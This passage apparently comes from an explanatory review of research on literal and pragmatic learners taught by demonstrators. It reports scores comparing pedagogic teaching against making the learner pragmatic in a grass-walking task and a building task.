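Milli and Dragan end by suggesting instead that we keep the learner simple and help people teach it. People can predict a simple learner more easily, and a literal learner doesn't need to guess whether a person is teaching. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) examines whether untrained people become better teachers by watching how a learning program responds to the examples they choose, and whether this depends on the program.

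On the grass, replacing the fixed demonstrator with a pedagogic teacher improves the literal learner's score from −0.48 to −0.34. Making the learner pragmatic as well raises it only to −0.31, so better teaching alone provides more than four fifths of the total gain, without any risk that the learner will read too much into an ordinary walk. In the building task, the literal learner earns 1.6 with either teacher, because neither of the teacher's two actions can lead it to build the low shape. To improve that score, the teacher would need another way to communicate, such as a third action that is a good move only for the low shape, or the learner would have to change.
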